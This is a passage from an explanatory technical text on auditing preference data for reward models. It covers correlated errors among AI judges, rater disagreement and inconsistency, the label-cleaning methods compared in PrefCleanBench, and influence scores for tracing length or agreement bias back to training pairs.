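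An extension called GLAD also estimates how difficult each pair is, so that a good rater who gets many hard pairs isn't mistaken for a careless one. It still assumes that every pair has one correct answer.

### Unanimous mistakes

If raters share a bias, they can all agree on a wrong label. The usual measures of disagreement can't detect this error, because they give a unanimous panel the same score whether it is right or wrong.

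Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often nine AI judges from seven model families erred on the same items. The judges labelled 1,000 language-inference items, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same label, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected of independent judges.

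The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. By the formula that reduced 1,000 raters to 48 in the stress example, the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Majority voting was 72% accurate, compared with about 94% for simulated independent judges with the same error rates. Dawid-Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of that gap, even with access to the correct answers.

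The same pattern appears in preference pairs. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten AI judges on 1,133 pairs and found an average error correlation of 0.206, so a unanimous verdict carried as much evidence as one from 3.5 independent judges. Even a modest correlation makes unanimous mistakes far more common. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated 14 advisers who were each right 70% of the time. All 14 were wrong on one item in 2,000 when the correlation was 0.2, and on one in 66 when it was 0.5. If their errors were independent, all 14 would be wrong on one item in 20 million.

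These results concern AI judges. Human raters may share fewer errors, but the same arithmetic applies to them, and to agreement among reward models.

### Raters who want different things

Dawid-Skene also goes wrong when raters have different aims, since it tends to treat the smaller group as inaccurate. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not part of the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the criterion they had in mind.

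A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on pooled labels provably ranks responses by Borda count, which is a response's average probability of beating the alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate points for every rival ranked below it. The training loss is lowest when each response's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, equals its observed average. Responses with higher scores have higher predicted win rates, so the scores follow the order of the observed averages. The proof assumes unlimited data, a fully flexible model and comparisons drawn evenly from all possible pairs, which are conditions that hold only roughly in practice.

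Suppose answer A is brief, B is moderately detailed and C is long. The 60% of raters who like brevity rank them A, B, C. The other 40% like detail but dislike excess, so they rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (brief) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B (moderate) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C (long) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

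The reward model ranks B first, although 60% of raters prefer A to both alternatives. Its scores imply that 58% of raters would choose B over A, but only 40% would. B may be a fair compromise, but a developer would be wrong to read the scores as the majority's preference. The ranking also depends on C, because A would win without it. Raters can also gain by lying, since A would come first if the 60% claimed to prefer C to B.

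Pooling can hurt a minority more seriously. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose users are mostly from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. If the information is a slight nuisance to 80% of users, worth −1 to each, and is worth +10 to each of the other 20%, including it has an average value of +1.2. But users choose the response without it in 80% of comparisons, so the reward model scores that response 1.39 points higher. Comparisons record which response a rater prefers but not by how much, and the researchers prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone.

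Every rater in these examples answers honestly, so an audit for wrong labels would find none. An experiment with HH-RLHF suggests that combining such labels still causes harm. The usual reward model is trained on that dataset's helpfulness and harmlessness labels together, with no indication of which criterion applied to each pair. On prompts written to trick an assistant into harmful answers, a model trained on both sets of labels scored the harmful response higher 25.1% of the time, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels.

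Siththaranjan and colleagues propose reward models that predict a distribution of scores, an idea Zhang and colleagues later developed. Ranking responses by a pessimistic estimate from one of these models reduced the 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The predicted distributions can also be used to measure how much of the variation in scores the text explains. In one version, that share was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but 0.53 for the two combined. The lower combined share suggests that the pooled data mix different aims. When Zhang and colleagues used the same approach to find individual pairs that divided raters, its AUROC was only 0.55 to 0.57, so it is more useful for checking a whole dataset.

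### Raters without a settled preference

Some labels may not reflect any preference. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research showing that people often give answers, called non-attitudes, to questions on which they have no opinion. The paper recommends four tests of whether a rater has a stable preference: ask the same question again later, reword it without changing its meaning, reverse the order of the responses, and compare answers to different questions about the same value.

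The researchers tried some of these tests on two existing datasets. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which the same person scored an identical prompt and response at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged 25 of the 44 cases to be non-attitudes and 14 to be preferences the rater had constructed on the spot, for example by focusing on caution one day and helpfulness the next. They selected only inconsistent cases, so these shares do not show how common non-attitudes are overall.

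PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were, includes three pairs of prompts that make the same request in different words. Of the paired ratings, 16.7% differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to one version of a dangerous request about a nuclear reactor and zero to the other.

To test how inconsistency affects the combined verdict, the researchers had to measure each rater's inconsistency. Because PluriHarms has no repeated questions, they compared how much a rater's scores varied among prompts on the same theme with how much they varied within random groups of prompts that the same person had rated. They then simulated panels of five raters, with and without the more inconsistent ones, which gave the figure of 18.6% reversed verdicts mentioned earlier.

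Raters with below-median inconsistency gave harm ratings averaging 13.19 points higher, out of 100, than those above the median. The abstract also says that filtering shifts mean ratings by over 13 points, but if the two halves are equal in size, removing the inconsistent half would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points. An appendix gives the number of reversals, which was 17 prompts when only the more consistent raters voted and 11 when only the less consistent ones did. Some of these reversals may be due to the small panels.

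The measure of inconsistency can also penalize careful raters. A theme can include both mild and serious prompts, so a rater who distinguishes between them may look inconsistent, while one who rates every prompt as very harmful looks reliable. That could explain part of the link between consistency and severity. The 18.6% therefore shows that the choice of raters matters, but not that the filtered verdicts are more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

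### Does filtering silence minorities?

Removing raters may remove unpopular views along with careless answers. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic traits, politics and psychological measures explained almost none of the differences in raters' inconsistency in PluriHarms. This partly addresses the concern, because filtering would probably not remove one demographic group much more than another. The analysis included only 97 raters, so it could have missed small differences.

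But raters in a minority can also share an opinion. The inconsistent raters in PluriHarms were more permissive about harm, so removing them makes the combined verdict stricter. That is an improvement if they were permissive because they weren't paying attention, but if they held a considered view, removing them favors one side of a real dispute. The demographic analysis would not reveal this bias.

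The objection applies most strongly to filters based on agreement with other raters, because a person with a steady minority view will fail them however carefully they work. A repeated-question test is fairer because the same person will pass it. An auditor who filters raters should use repeated questions where possible, then check whether the remaining raters' verdicts differ noticeably from those of the removed raters. If they do, someone should read a sample of the removed labels before discarding them.

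### Deciding what to do with a disputed label

The cheapest way to start is to have the same raters judge some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. At 50 cents a label, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Reversing the response order in some repeats would also reveal whether a rater tends to choose the first response.

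On pairs with a clear answer, a rater who makes random errors at rate e will give the same label twice with probability (1 − e)² + e², or 82% if e is 10%. Twenty repeated pairs give only a rough estimate of this probability. If a rater repeats 15 of 20 labels, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 53% to 89%, so the test can identify raters who answer almost at random but can't rank the rest. When a rater reverses a disputed label, the auditor can treat it as a tie or leave it out. Stable labels need further investigation, because a biased rater can be perfectly consistent.

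If the raters stand by their labels, the auditor should clarify the instructions and ask them to compare the pair again. The new instructions might specify how to read an ambiguous prompt, or ask for separate judgements of accuracy, completeness and length. Separate judgements help to distinguish raters who prefer detail from raters who mistakenly believe the longer answer is more accurate. If the raters now agree, the original task was probably unclear, and other pairs with the same ambiguity need new labels too. Agreement after clarification shows only that the raters are applying the same rule, so whoever writes the rule should be able to justify it.

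Raters who still disagree after receiving clear instructions may have different aims. To check, the auditor compares how groups of raters, such as specialists and lay users or speakers of different first languages, judge many response pairs of the same kind. A single pair is weak evidence, but a group that consistently chooses, for example, shorter answers probably does prefer them. The developer then has to decide whose preference the system should follow, or whether it should respond differently to different users. Until then, recording the split between raters preserves more information than recording only the majority vote.

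Experts are the most expensive raters, so they should handle the disputes that depend on facts or specialist skill, such as whether a drug dose is safe or a piece of code works. Their verdicts can go into the trusted set. An expert's opinion on whether an answer should be brief or friendly counts no more than any other rater's. Experts should also review a random sample of the pairs on which everyone agreed, because reviewing only disputed pairs would miss any error that all the raters share.

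## Flagging and filtering suspect examples with model scores

People can carefully relabel a few hundred preference pairs, but HH-RLHF (also called Anthropic-HH) has about 160,000. To clean a dataset of that size, engineers use models to score every pair and flag labels that look doubtful, then remove the flagged pairs or flip their labels. The choice of scoring model largely determines which wrong labels are missed.

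### Reward gaps averaged over several training runs

The easiest scorer to obtain is a reward model fitted to the suspect data itself. Its scores vary somewhat with the order of the training examples, so in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF in different random orders. They then averaged the reward gap (the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's) for each pair. The average was negative for about 25% of the pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels. In one of these pairs, a user asked how to study efficiently for a test, and the rater preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice. The average gap for this pair was −5.86.

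Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel the validation set to see whether low gaps indicate wrong labels. GPT-4 agreed with the original labels on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest gaps, 54.4% of pairs with gaps near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest gaps.

Wang and colleagues also sorted the training data by gap and trained a new reward model on each tenth. Models trained on the two lowest tenths predicted the validation labels worse than chance, and flipping the training labels improved them. This is weaker evidence, because the validation labels came from the same pool of raters, so flipping correct labels that contradicted a shared bias would also look like an improvement. They recommend flipping only if "you can accurately identify noisy preference data".

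The method assumes that most labels for each kind of example are right, so that the wrong ones stand out. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), which corrects labels on individual reasoning steps, states a similar assumption. It relies on strong disagreement between model and label only after an earlier filter has left few wrong labels. *CleanRM* (2026) explains that when most labels for some kind of example are wrong, the model learns the wrong labels. In the earlier length example, all ten models would do so, and the detector would miss the errors, which belong in the cell of the four-cell table where the label is wrong and the model agrees with it.

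Averaging removes only the errors that differ between training runs, and many errors are the same across runs. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, two AI judges that differed only in random seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. The second judge added only 0.11 of an independent vote.

### Committee votes

Public reward models from other developers are less likely to have memorised the errors in the suspect data. For this reason, *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) uses a committee of six such models, all with high scores on RewardBench. Each model votes against a label if it gives the rejected response a higher score than the chosen one. One version of the detector flags a pair when all six models vote against the label, and the other when at least four do.

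Suppose each of the six models disagrees with 70% of wrong labels and 20% of right ones. If their errors were independent, the majority rule would flag 74% of the wrong labels and under 2% of the right ones. The unanimous rule would flag only 12% of the wrong labels and almost none of the right ones. If all six models always gave the same results, both rules would do no better than a single model.

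Real committees fall in between. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* provided as much evidence as 2.9 independent ones. More accurate judges also made correlated errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy on 400 RewardBench pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Combining six frontier models with five weaker open-weight models raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

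A panel's variety therefore matters more than its size. Kohli found that the first five of nine judges supplied 90% of the panel's independent evidence, and that the full panel was never meaningfully more accurate than its best member. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports that combining reward models works particularly well when the models differ in their pretraining, but fails where they all share an error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that the spread of the models' scores does not reveal a shared error either.

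A committee using the majority rule misses a wrong label when at least half its members agree with the label. Under the unanimous rule, it misses the label if even one member agrees.

With a small trusted set, an auditor can measure how much the judges' errors overlap and discount redundant votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* proposes dividing the number of judges who support a verdict by the square root of the sum of all entries in their error-correlation matrix. Eight judges who agree score 2.83 if their errors are independent, but 1.83 if each pair's errors have a correlation of 0.2, which is less than four independent judges would score. This correction helped when most judges shared the same errors, but a different correction worked better when the errors were concentrated in a small group. On eight factuality datasets, a procedure for choosing among the rules always selected plain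 majority voting.

### A language model as judge

A general-purpose language model can also check labels, and its advantage is that it can follow a written standard. Yeh and Li asked GPT-4o to score both responses in each pair from 1 to 10, showing them in random order, and flagged the pair if the rejected response scored higher. They estimate that this costs about $350 for all of Anthropic-HH. The committee took less than six hours on four H200 processors, while training and running eight reward models on the suspect data took up to 16 hours.

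This detector depends on the standard being sound and the judge applying it correctly. It misses any wrong label that matches the judge's own preference, whether that comes from its training or its instructions. Yeh and Li instruct the judge to rate "level of detail" alongside harmlessness and helpfulness. Such a judge might accept a label that wrongly favours a padded answer and flag one that correctly favours a concise answer.

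### Low model confidence

The three detectors above look for labels that conflict with a model's predictions. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, instead discard pairs on which the model's prediction is uncertain. They train an initial reward model on all the data and keep the pairs with the largest absolute reward gaps. They checked this on 512 pairs from HH-RLHF that GPT-4 had judged 12 times each. GPT-4 agreed with 83% of the labels in the fifth of pairs with the largest absolute gaps, and with fewer than half in the fifth with the smallest.

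The method assumes that raters would be closely divided on a pair with a small gap, so one rater's vote would not reliably predict the majority's choice. Zhang and colleagues' results cast doubt on this assumption, since small gaps in their reward models did not identify the pairs on which raters disagreed.

Taking the absolute value also discards which response the model preferred, so the pair about studying for a test, with its gap of −5.86, would count as high-quality data. A low-confidence filter can therefore miss both kinds of wrong label in the four-cell table, those the model has learned with high confidence and those it contradicts with high confidence.

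Lin and colleagues justify the filter by comparing the loss on a single label with the expected loss over many raters. For a pair with gap g and preference probability p, the squared difference between these losses is (1 − p)²g². They average the two factors separately and conclude that large gaps reduce the difference. But their model computes p from g, so the factors are not independent. When p = σ(g), the product is zero at a gap of zero, peaks at a gap of about 1.3 and then falls towards zero. The formula therefore doesn't justify discarding the pairs with the smallest gaps first, so the case for the filter depends on experiments.

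### How a filter changes the error rate

Suppose 13% of 10,000 pairs have wrong labels, as in the earlier audit example, and a detector flags 60% of the wrong labels and 20% of the right ones.

| | Wrong labels | Right labels | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 780 | 1,740 | 2,520 | 31% |
| Kept | 520 | 6,960 | 7,480 | 7% |

Most of the flags are false because correct labels are almost seven times as common as wrong ones, while the detector flags wrong labels at only three times the rate of correct ones. Removing the flagged pairs still cuts the error rate from 13% to 7%, but it also discards a fifth of the correct labels. Flipping the flagged labels instead would fix 780 wrong labels and make 1,740 correct ones wrong, raising the error rate to 23%.

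Removing the flagged pairs lowers the error rate whenever the detector flags wrong labels at a higher rate than right ones. Flipping their labels lowers it only if more than half of the flagged labels are wrong, which in this example means the detector must flag fewer than 9% of the right labels. Flipping gives a lower error rate than removal only if the flipped pairs have a lower error rate than the pairs the filter kept, which here requires about 93% of the flagged labels to be wrong.

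### A benchmark of 13 cleaning methods

Yeh and Li compared 13 methods in the PrefCleanBench benchmark. Eight use the reward-gap, committee and judge detectors, each with removal and flipping. To apply the reward-gap detector, they averaged the gap across eight models and treated the pairs with the lowest averages as suspect.

The other five methods use rules about data quality. Two keep only 6,000 prompts, selected for complexity or variety, without examining the labels. The other three use an "instruction-following difficulty" score, which measures how much the prompt helps a language model predict the response. One of these removes pairs whose chosen response has an unsuitable score. The other two compare the chosen and rejected responses and remove or flip the suspect pairs.

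The main experiment applied each method to four datasets and trained Llama3-8B on the cleaned data. The model was first trained to imitate the chosen responses, then trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO uses the same loss as reward model training, but a response's score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability at the start of DPO. The benchmark therefore tests whether cleaned data produce a better language model, not what happens when a policy is optimised against a reward model fitted to those data.

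Yeh and Li measured the results in two ways. The win-tie rate is the share of 200 test prompts on which GPT-4o judged the model trained on cleaned data at least as good as the one trained on the original data. The average reward is the mean score that a separate "gold" reward model gave to the trained model's responses. The table gives the average reward.

| Cleaning method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
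|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| AI judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| AI judge, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous committee, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous committee, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Committee majority, remove | **7.29** | **4.25** | **8.48** | **6.83** |
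| Committee majority, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Complex prompts only | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| Varied prompts only | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |
| Difficulty of chosen response, remove | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |
| Difficulty gap, remove | 5.82 | 3.99 | 7.11 | 6.75 |
| Difficulty gap, flip | 5.33 | 4.07 | 5.23 | 5.50 |

Removing pairs on a committee majority gave the highest average reward on all four datasets. Its win-tie rates were 70.5%, 65%, 77% and 75%.

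Yeh and Li conclude from these results that several judges are better than one. But the single judge was GPT-4o and the committee consisted of specialised reward models, so the judges differed in kind as well as number. They also suggest that a single judge keeps about half of the pairs in which both responses are harmful, whereas mixed committee votes make removal more likely. Under the voting rule, mixed votes should make removal less likely, because six models voting at random would produce four or more objections only 34% of the time. Their explanation could still hold if GPT-4o often gave both responses the same score, because a tie would leave the pair in the dataset.

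### Why removal usually beats flipping

Five of the detectors in the benchmark have both a removal and a flipping version. Across the four datasets, removal gave the higher average reward in 16 of 20 comparisons. The filter arithmetic suggests that this is partly because flipping makes a correct label wrong whenever the detector flags it by mistake.

A second reason is that many flagged pairs have no good label to restore. Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee majority had flagged and 50 it had kept. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions with no product data. The responses tended to be generic or invented. Flipping the label on such a pair still trains the model to prefer one poor response over another, and removing the pair avoids this.

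Flipping a label makes more sense than removing it when the label is probably a plain mistake. On Anthropic-HH, flipping the labels that all six models opposed gave an average reward of 6.84, compared with 6.28 for removing them. Yeh and colleagues had already combined the two treatments on that dataset, flipping the labels that none of their eight reward models supported, removing the harmlessness pairs with low agreement, and keeping the rest. The resulting model won or tied in 77% of 100 comparisons with the model trained on the original data, a higher rate than any alternative they tried.

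The results for PKU-SafeRLHF are harder to explain. Removing the pairs that a majority of the six models oppose also removes every pair that all six oppose. Yet removing only the unanimously opposed pairs cut the average reward from 6.32 to 3.27, while removing all the majority-opposed pairs raised it to 8.48. Two other reward models ranked these three outcomes in the same order, so the difference is not specific to one scorer. Training on this dataset may be unstable. The benchmark's tables give one score for each condition, with no range across repeated runs, so even large differences warrant some caution.

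### How much to remove

The reward-gap and difficulty methods require the engineer to choose what share of the data to treat as suspect. Yeh and Li tried four shares. The table shows the average reward after removing the pairs with the lowest reward gaps.

| Share removed | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| 10% | 6.14 | 3.99 | 6.00 | 5.66 |
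| 20% | 5.93 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| 30% | 6.33 | 3.84 | 5.88 | 6.40 |
| 40% | 6.06 | 3.73 | 5.87 | 6.54 |

They conclude that removing 20% to 30% of the examples works best, which is close to the share of examples with negative gaps in HH-RLHF. Their results support this only loosely. On UltraFeedback, each additional 10% removed lowered the reward, and on HelpSteer2, removing the least gave the worst result. The main comparison also uses a favourable removal percentage for each dataset, chosen after the results were known, which gives these methods an advantage over the committee and the AI judge.

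Lin and colleagues removed much more, 40% to 60% of HH-RLHF. They trained reward models on the filtered data and then optimised policies against them, which the benchmark did not do. GPT-4 compared each policy's outputs with the dataset's preferred responses. For Llama-2-7B, the win rate rose from 80.1% with all the data to 89.8% with the 60% of pairs that had the largest absolute gaps. For Mistral-7B, it rose from 64.3% to 75.0% with half the data. Performance generally fell when they kept less than half, which they suggest was because the remaining preferences were too simple and uniform.

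In a related result, Wang and colleagues found that the tenth of the data with the largest gaps did not train the best reward model, perhaps because those pairs contain simple patterns that a model can learn without judging quality. Length could be one such pattern, so keeping only high-confidence pairs might increase the share of examples that teach a shortcut.

### Other algorithms and base models

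The gains from majority removal mostly carried over to other preference-training algorithms. Yeh and Li repeated the experiment with seven alternatives to DPO, and average reward rose in 26 of 28 combinations of algorithm and dataset. The exceptions were CPO on HelpSteer2, where it fell from 6.92 to 4.31, and KTO on PKU-SafeRLHF, where it fell from 3.83 to 3.37. GPT-4o still gave the versions trained on cleaned data win-tie rates of 70.5% and 63.5% in these two cases, so average reward can fall even when the win-tie rate favors the cleaned data.

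Keeping only complex prompts produced a higher average reward than majority removal in most tests with KTO and rDPO. Yeh and Li suggest that these algorithms already tolerate wrong labels and so gain more from informative prompts.

The effect of filtering depended more on the dataset than on the algorithm. With four other base models, majority removal raised average reward in all eight tests on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only three of the eight on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, and one of those three gains was 0.004. The same filter may therefore not help on a different dataset.

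### How reliable the measurements are

The "gold" reward model can also make mistakes, and it may share the committee's biases. If both favour long answers, the committee will tend to remove labels that favour short ones, and the gold model will score the resulting policy higher for writing long answers. The gold model and one committee member both use 8-billion-parameter models from the Llama 3 family, and two more members use other Llama 3 models, though this does not prove that they share a bias.

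Yeh and Li partly address this by scoring the trained models with two other reward models, QRM and OffsetBias. QRM comes from the same developer as a member of the committee. OffsetBias is the more useful check because its developers trained it on data meant to reduce known biases in AI judges. Across the three scorers and four datasets, majority removal beat no cleaning in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was UltraFeedback scored by QRM, where none of the 13 methods beat the original data.

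The win-tie rate has its own problems. GPT-4o judged the responses with the same instructions it had used to clean the data, including the request to consider level of detail. Ties also count as successes, so two equally good models that tied on 30% of prompts would each have a win-tie rate of 65%, not 50%. On UltraFeedback, all 13 methods had win-tie rates of at least 58%, although only three raised the average reward. The researchers report high agreement between GPT-4o and human judgement on 50 prompts, but they checked this only for majority removal on Anthropic-HH.

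Even a real improvement would not prove that a filter had removed wrong labels. Keeping only complex prompts raised the average reward on Anthropic-HH from 6.00 to 6.72, although that method does not use the labels. The benchmark also has no control that removes pairs at random. Lin and colleagues included one, and their best random subset for Mistral-7B had a win rate of 68.8%, compared with 64.3% for the full dataset. Choosing the best of several subsets may have inflated that result, but a gain of this size shows why the control is necessary.

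Yeh and Li acknowledge that they have no ground truth for the labels, so they cannot measure recall (the share of wrong labels a detector catches) or the false positive rate (the share of correct labels it flags). In the worked example, these were assumed to be 60% and 20%. Without these two rates, nobody can calculate how many wrong labels remain in a cleaned dataset.

### What filtering may do to systematic errors

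A single recall figure can also hide large differences between kinds of error. Suppose the shorter answer is better in 2,500 of the 10,000 pairs, and raters mislabel 500 of these because they prefer longer answers. The other 800 wrong labels are random slips among the remaining 7,500 pairs. If the scoring models also favour longer answers, they might catch 90% of the slips but only 12% of the length errors. They might also falsely flag half of the right labels that favour a shorter answer, compared with 11% of the other right labels. In total, they would flag 780 wrong labels and about 1,740 right ones, the same as in the first example.

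| Better answer | Wrong labels before removal | Wrong labels after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 500 of 2,500 (20%) | 440 of 1,440 (31%) |
| Longer | 800 of 7,500 (11%) | 80 of 6,040 (1%) |
| All pairs | 1,300 of 10,000 (13%) | 520 of 7,480 (7%) |

Filtering cuts the overall error rate by almost half but raises it where the raters were biased. Length errors make up 38% of the wrong labels before filtering and 85% after. A reward model trained on the filtered data would have fewer examples showing that a shorter answer can be better, and a larger share of the labels on such pairs would be wrong.

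The detection rates here are invented, and PrefCleanBench cannot show how realistic they are. Lin and colleagues offer a more direct test because they checked their reward models for sycophancy and other undesirable tendencies after filtering. The results fluctuated with the share of data kept. Lin and colleagues say the filtered models favoured the biased answers less overall, but also that the level of bias was essentially unchanged.

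An auditor can measure recall for a particular bias by planting errors. The auditor takes trusted pairs in which the shorter answer is better, flips the labels to favour the longer one, and counts how many of the flipped pairs the detector flags. A committee or an AI judge only needs to score these pairs. A detector fitted to the suspect data must be refitted with many such errors included, because it may learn to agree with them. Random flips would make the test too easy because, as Pan and colleagues point out, errors in preference data usually depend on the example.

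## Tracing a known bias to the examples that teach it

The detectors described so far flag labels that contradict a model's predictions, so they tend to miss errors that the model also makes. An auditor who already suspects a particular bias can instead look for the training pairs that push the reward model towards it. To do this, the auditor needs a way to measure the bias and a small trusted set of examples that contradict it.

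### Changing one property at a time

To measure length bias, the auditor takes a few hundred responses, adds filler to each, and scores them before and after. Suppose 200 padded responses gain 0.3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2. The standard error is 1.2 / √200, or 0.085, so the 95% interval for the average gain runs from 0.13 to 0.47. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gain of 0.3 corresponds to a 57% predicted probability that a rater prefers the padded version.

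Comparing each response with its own edited version removes differences in topic and quality. But few edits change only one thing, and filler may also make a response sound friendlier or more fluent. The auditor should therefore try several kinds of filler and a control edit that rewords the response without lengthening it. If rewording alone adds 0.2 points, most of the 0.3-point increase from filler is not due to length.

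Agreement with the user is easier to isolate, because the auditor can change the prompt and keep the responses fixed. One version asks a neutral question, and the other also states the user's mistaken belief. The auditor takes one response that corrects the mistake and one that endorses it, and scores both under each prompt. If the correction scores 1.5 points higher than the endorsement under the neutral prompt but only 0.4 higher under the other, the user's opinion has moved the scores 1.1 points towards agreement. The auditor compares these differences rather than the raw scores because raters never compare responses to different prompts, so only differences within a prompt have a clear meaning.

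A bias can also show up in ordinary test data. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) uses the term "shortcut" for a property, such as length, tone or sycophancy, that accompanies the preferred response in training but isn't what makes it better. A reward model that relies on a shortcut ranks responses well on data where the shortcut tracks preference, and much worse on data where it doesn't. This drop in accuracy is weaker evidence of a bias than a test that varies only one property, since the new data may differ in other ways too.

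### What an influence score measures

These tests show that the reward model has a bias, but they don't identify the labels that caused it. An influence score estimates how much the loss on a chosen validation set would change if one training pair were given slightly more weight.

Let θ stand for the reward model's parameters and L(θ) for its average loss over the training pairs. Giving pair i a small extra weight ε means that training minimises L(θ) + εℓᵢ(θ), where ℓᵢ is the loss on that pair. At the new minimum, the gradient is zero:

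∇L(θ) + ε∇ℓᵢ(θ) = 0.

As ε rises from zero, the second term grows at the rate ∇ℓᵢ, and θ must shift so that the first term cancels it. The Hessian H, which is the matrix of second derivatives of L, gives the rate at which ∇L changes as θ moves. The parameters therefore move at the rate

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ.

If V is the validation loss, the chain rule gives the influence score:

influence of pair i = dV/dε = −∇V · H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ.

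A pair with a positive score raises the validation loss, so it is harmful by the standard of the validation set, while a pair with a negative score lowers it.

The gradient ∇ℓᵢ gives the direction in which pair i pushes the parameters. For the preference loss −ln σ(g), it equals −(1 − σ(g))∇g, where g is the reward gap. The factor 1 − σ(g) is the probability the model assigns to the response the rater rejected, so a pair the model already fits well pushes weakly. The inverse Hessian converts this push into a change in the parameters. The same push changes them less in directions that many other examples constrain, so a pair of a rare kind can have a large effect. The validation gradient ∇V then determines whether the change helps or harms.

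A toy reward model shows how the parts combine. Suppose it adds a weight for quality to a weight for length, every reward gap is currently zero, and the Hessian is the identity matrix, which leaves each push unchanged. The table gives the influence scores for four kinds of training pair under two validation pairs.

| The rater chose the response that is | Validation pair: the shorter response is better | Validation pair: equal quality, the shorter response preferred |
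|---|---|---|
| Longer and worse | +0.50 | +0.25 |
| Shorter and better | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Longer and better | 0 | +0.25 |
| Shorter and worse | 0 | −0.25 |

The first validation pair singles out the biased label. The second penalises every label that favours a longer response, including correct ones, because it contains no information about quality.

Reversing a label reverses the sign of its influence score, so two pairs with identical losses can have opposite scores. But a wrong label that the model has fitted confidently still gets a small score, because the factor 1 − σ(g) falls from 0.5 at a gap of zero to 0.12 at a gap of +2.

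The derivation also assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. Neither assumption holds for a large neural network, so the score is an approximation even if nobody simplifies the calculation.

### Making the calculation affordable

Min and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 by training about 42 million added parameters. The Hessian for those parameters would have about 1.8 quadrillion entries, far too many to store or invert. They therefore used an existing approximation called DataInf:

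H⁻¹ ≈ (1/nλ) Σ [I − vvᵀ / (λ + v · v)].

Here v is the gradient of one training pair, the sum runs over all n pairs, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a positive constant. Each term in the sum, divided by λ, is the exact inverse of the matrix λI + vvᵀ. DataInf averages these easily computed inverses instead of inverting the average of the matrices. The two results are not equal (for the numbers 1 and 3, the average of the inverses is 0.67 and the inverse of the average is 0.5), but this approximation reduces the whole calculation to dot products between gradients.

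Each gradient still takes up 160 megabytes, so 100,000 of them would fill 15.6 terabytes. Min and colleagues compress each gradient by shuffling its entries, multiplying each entry by +1 or −1 at random, dividing the result into 65,536 equal bins and adding up the entries in each bin. All gradients get the same shuffle and signs, so the dot products stay roughly the same. This shrinks each gradient to 256 kilobytes, so 100,000 fit into 24.4 gigabytes.

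For 100,000 training pairs and 1,000 validation pairs, DataInf without compression took 28.8 hours. The compressed version took 11.1 hours to prepare the gradients and 92 seconds to calculate the scores, and it detected bias about as well. Testing for a second bias can reuse the training gradients, so it should take little longer than computing gradients for a new validation set.

DataInf's worst-case error grows with the square of the number of parameters in each layer, and nobody can calculate exact scores for a model this large to measure the actual error. Min and colleagues instead checked whether DataInf's scores find biased labels.

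### Finding planted errors

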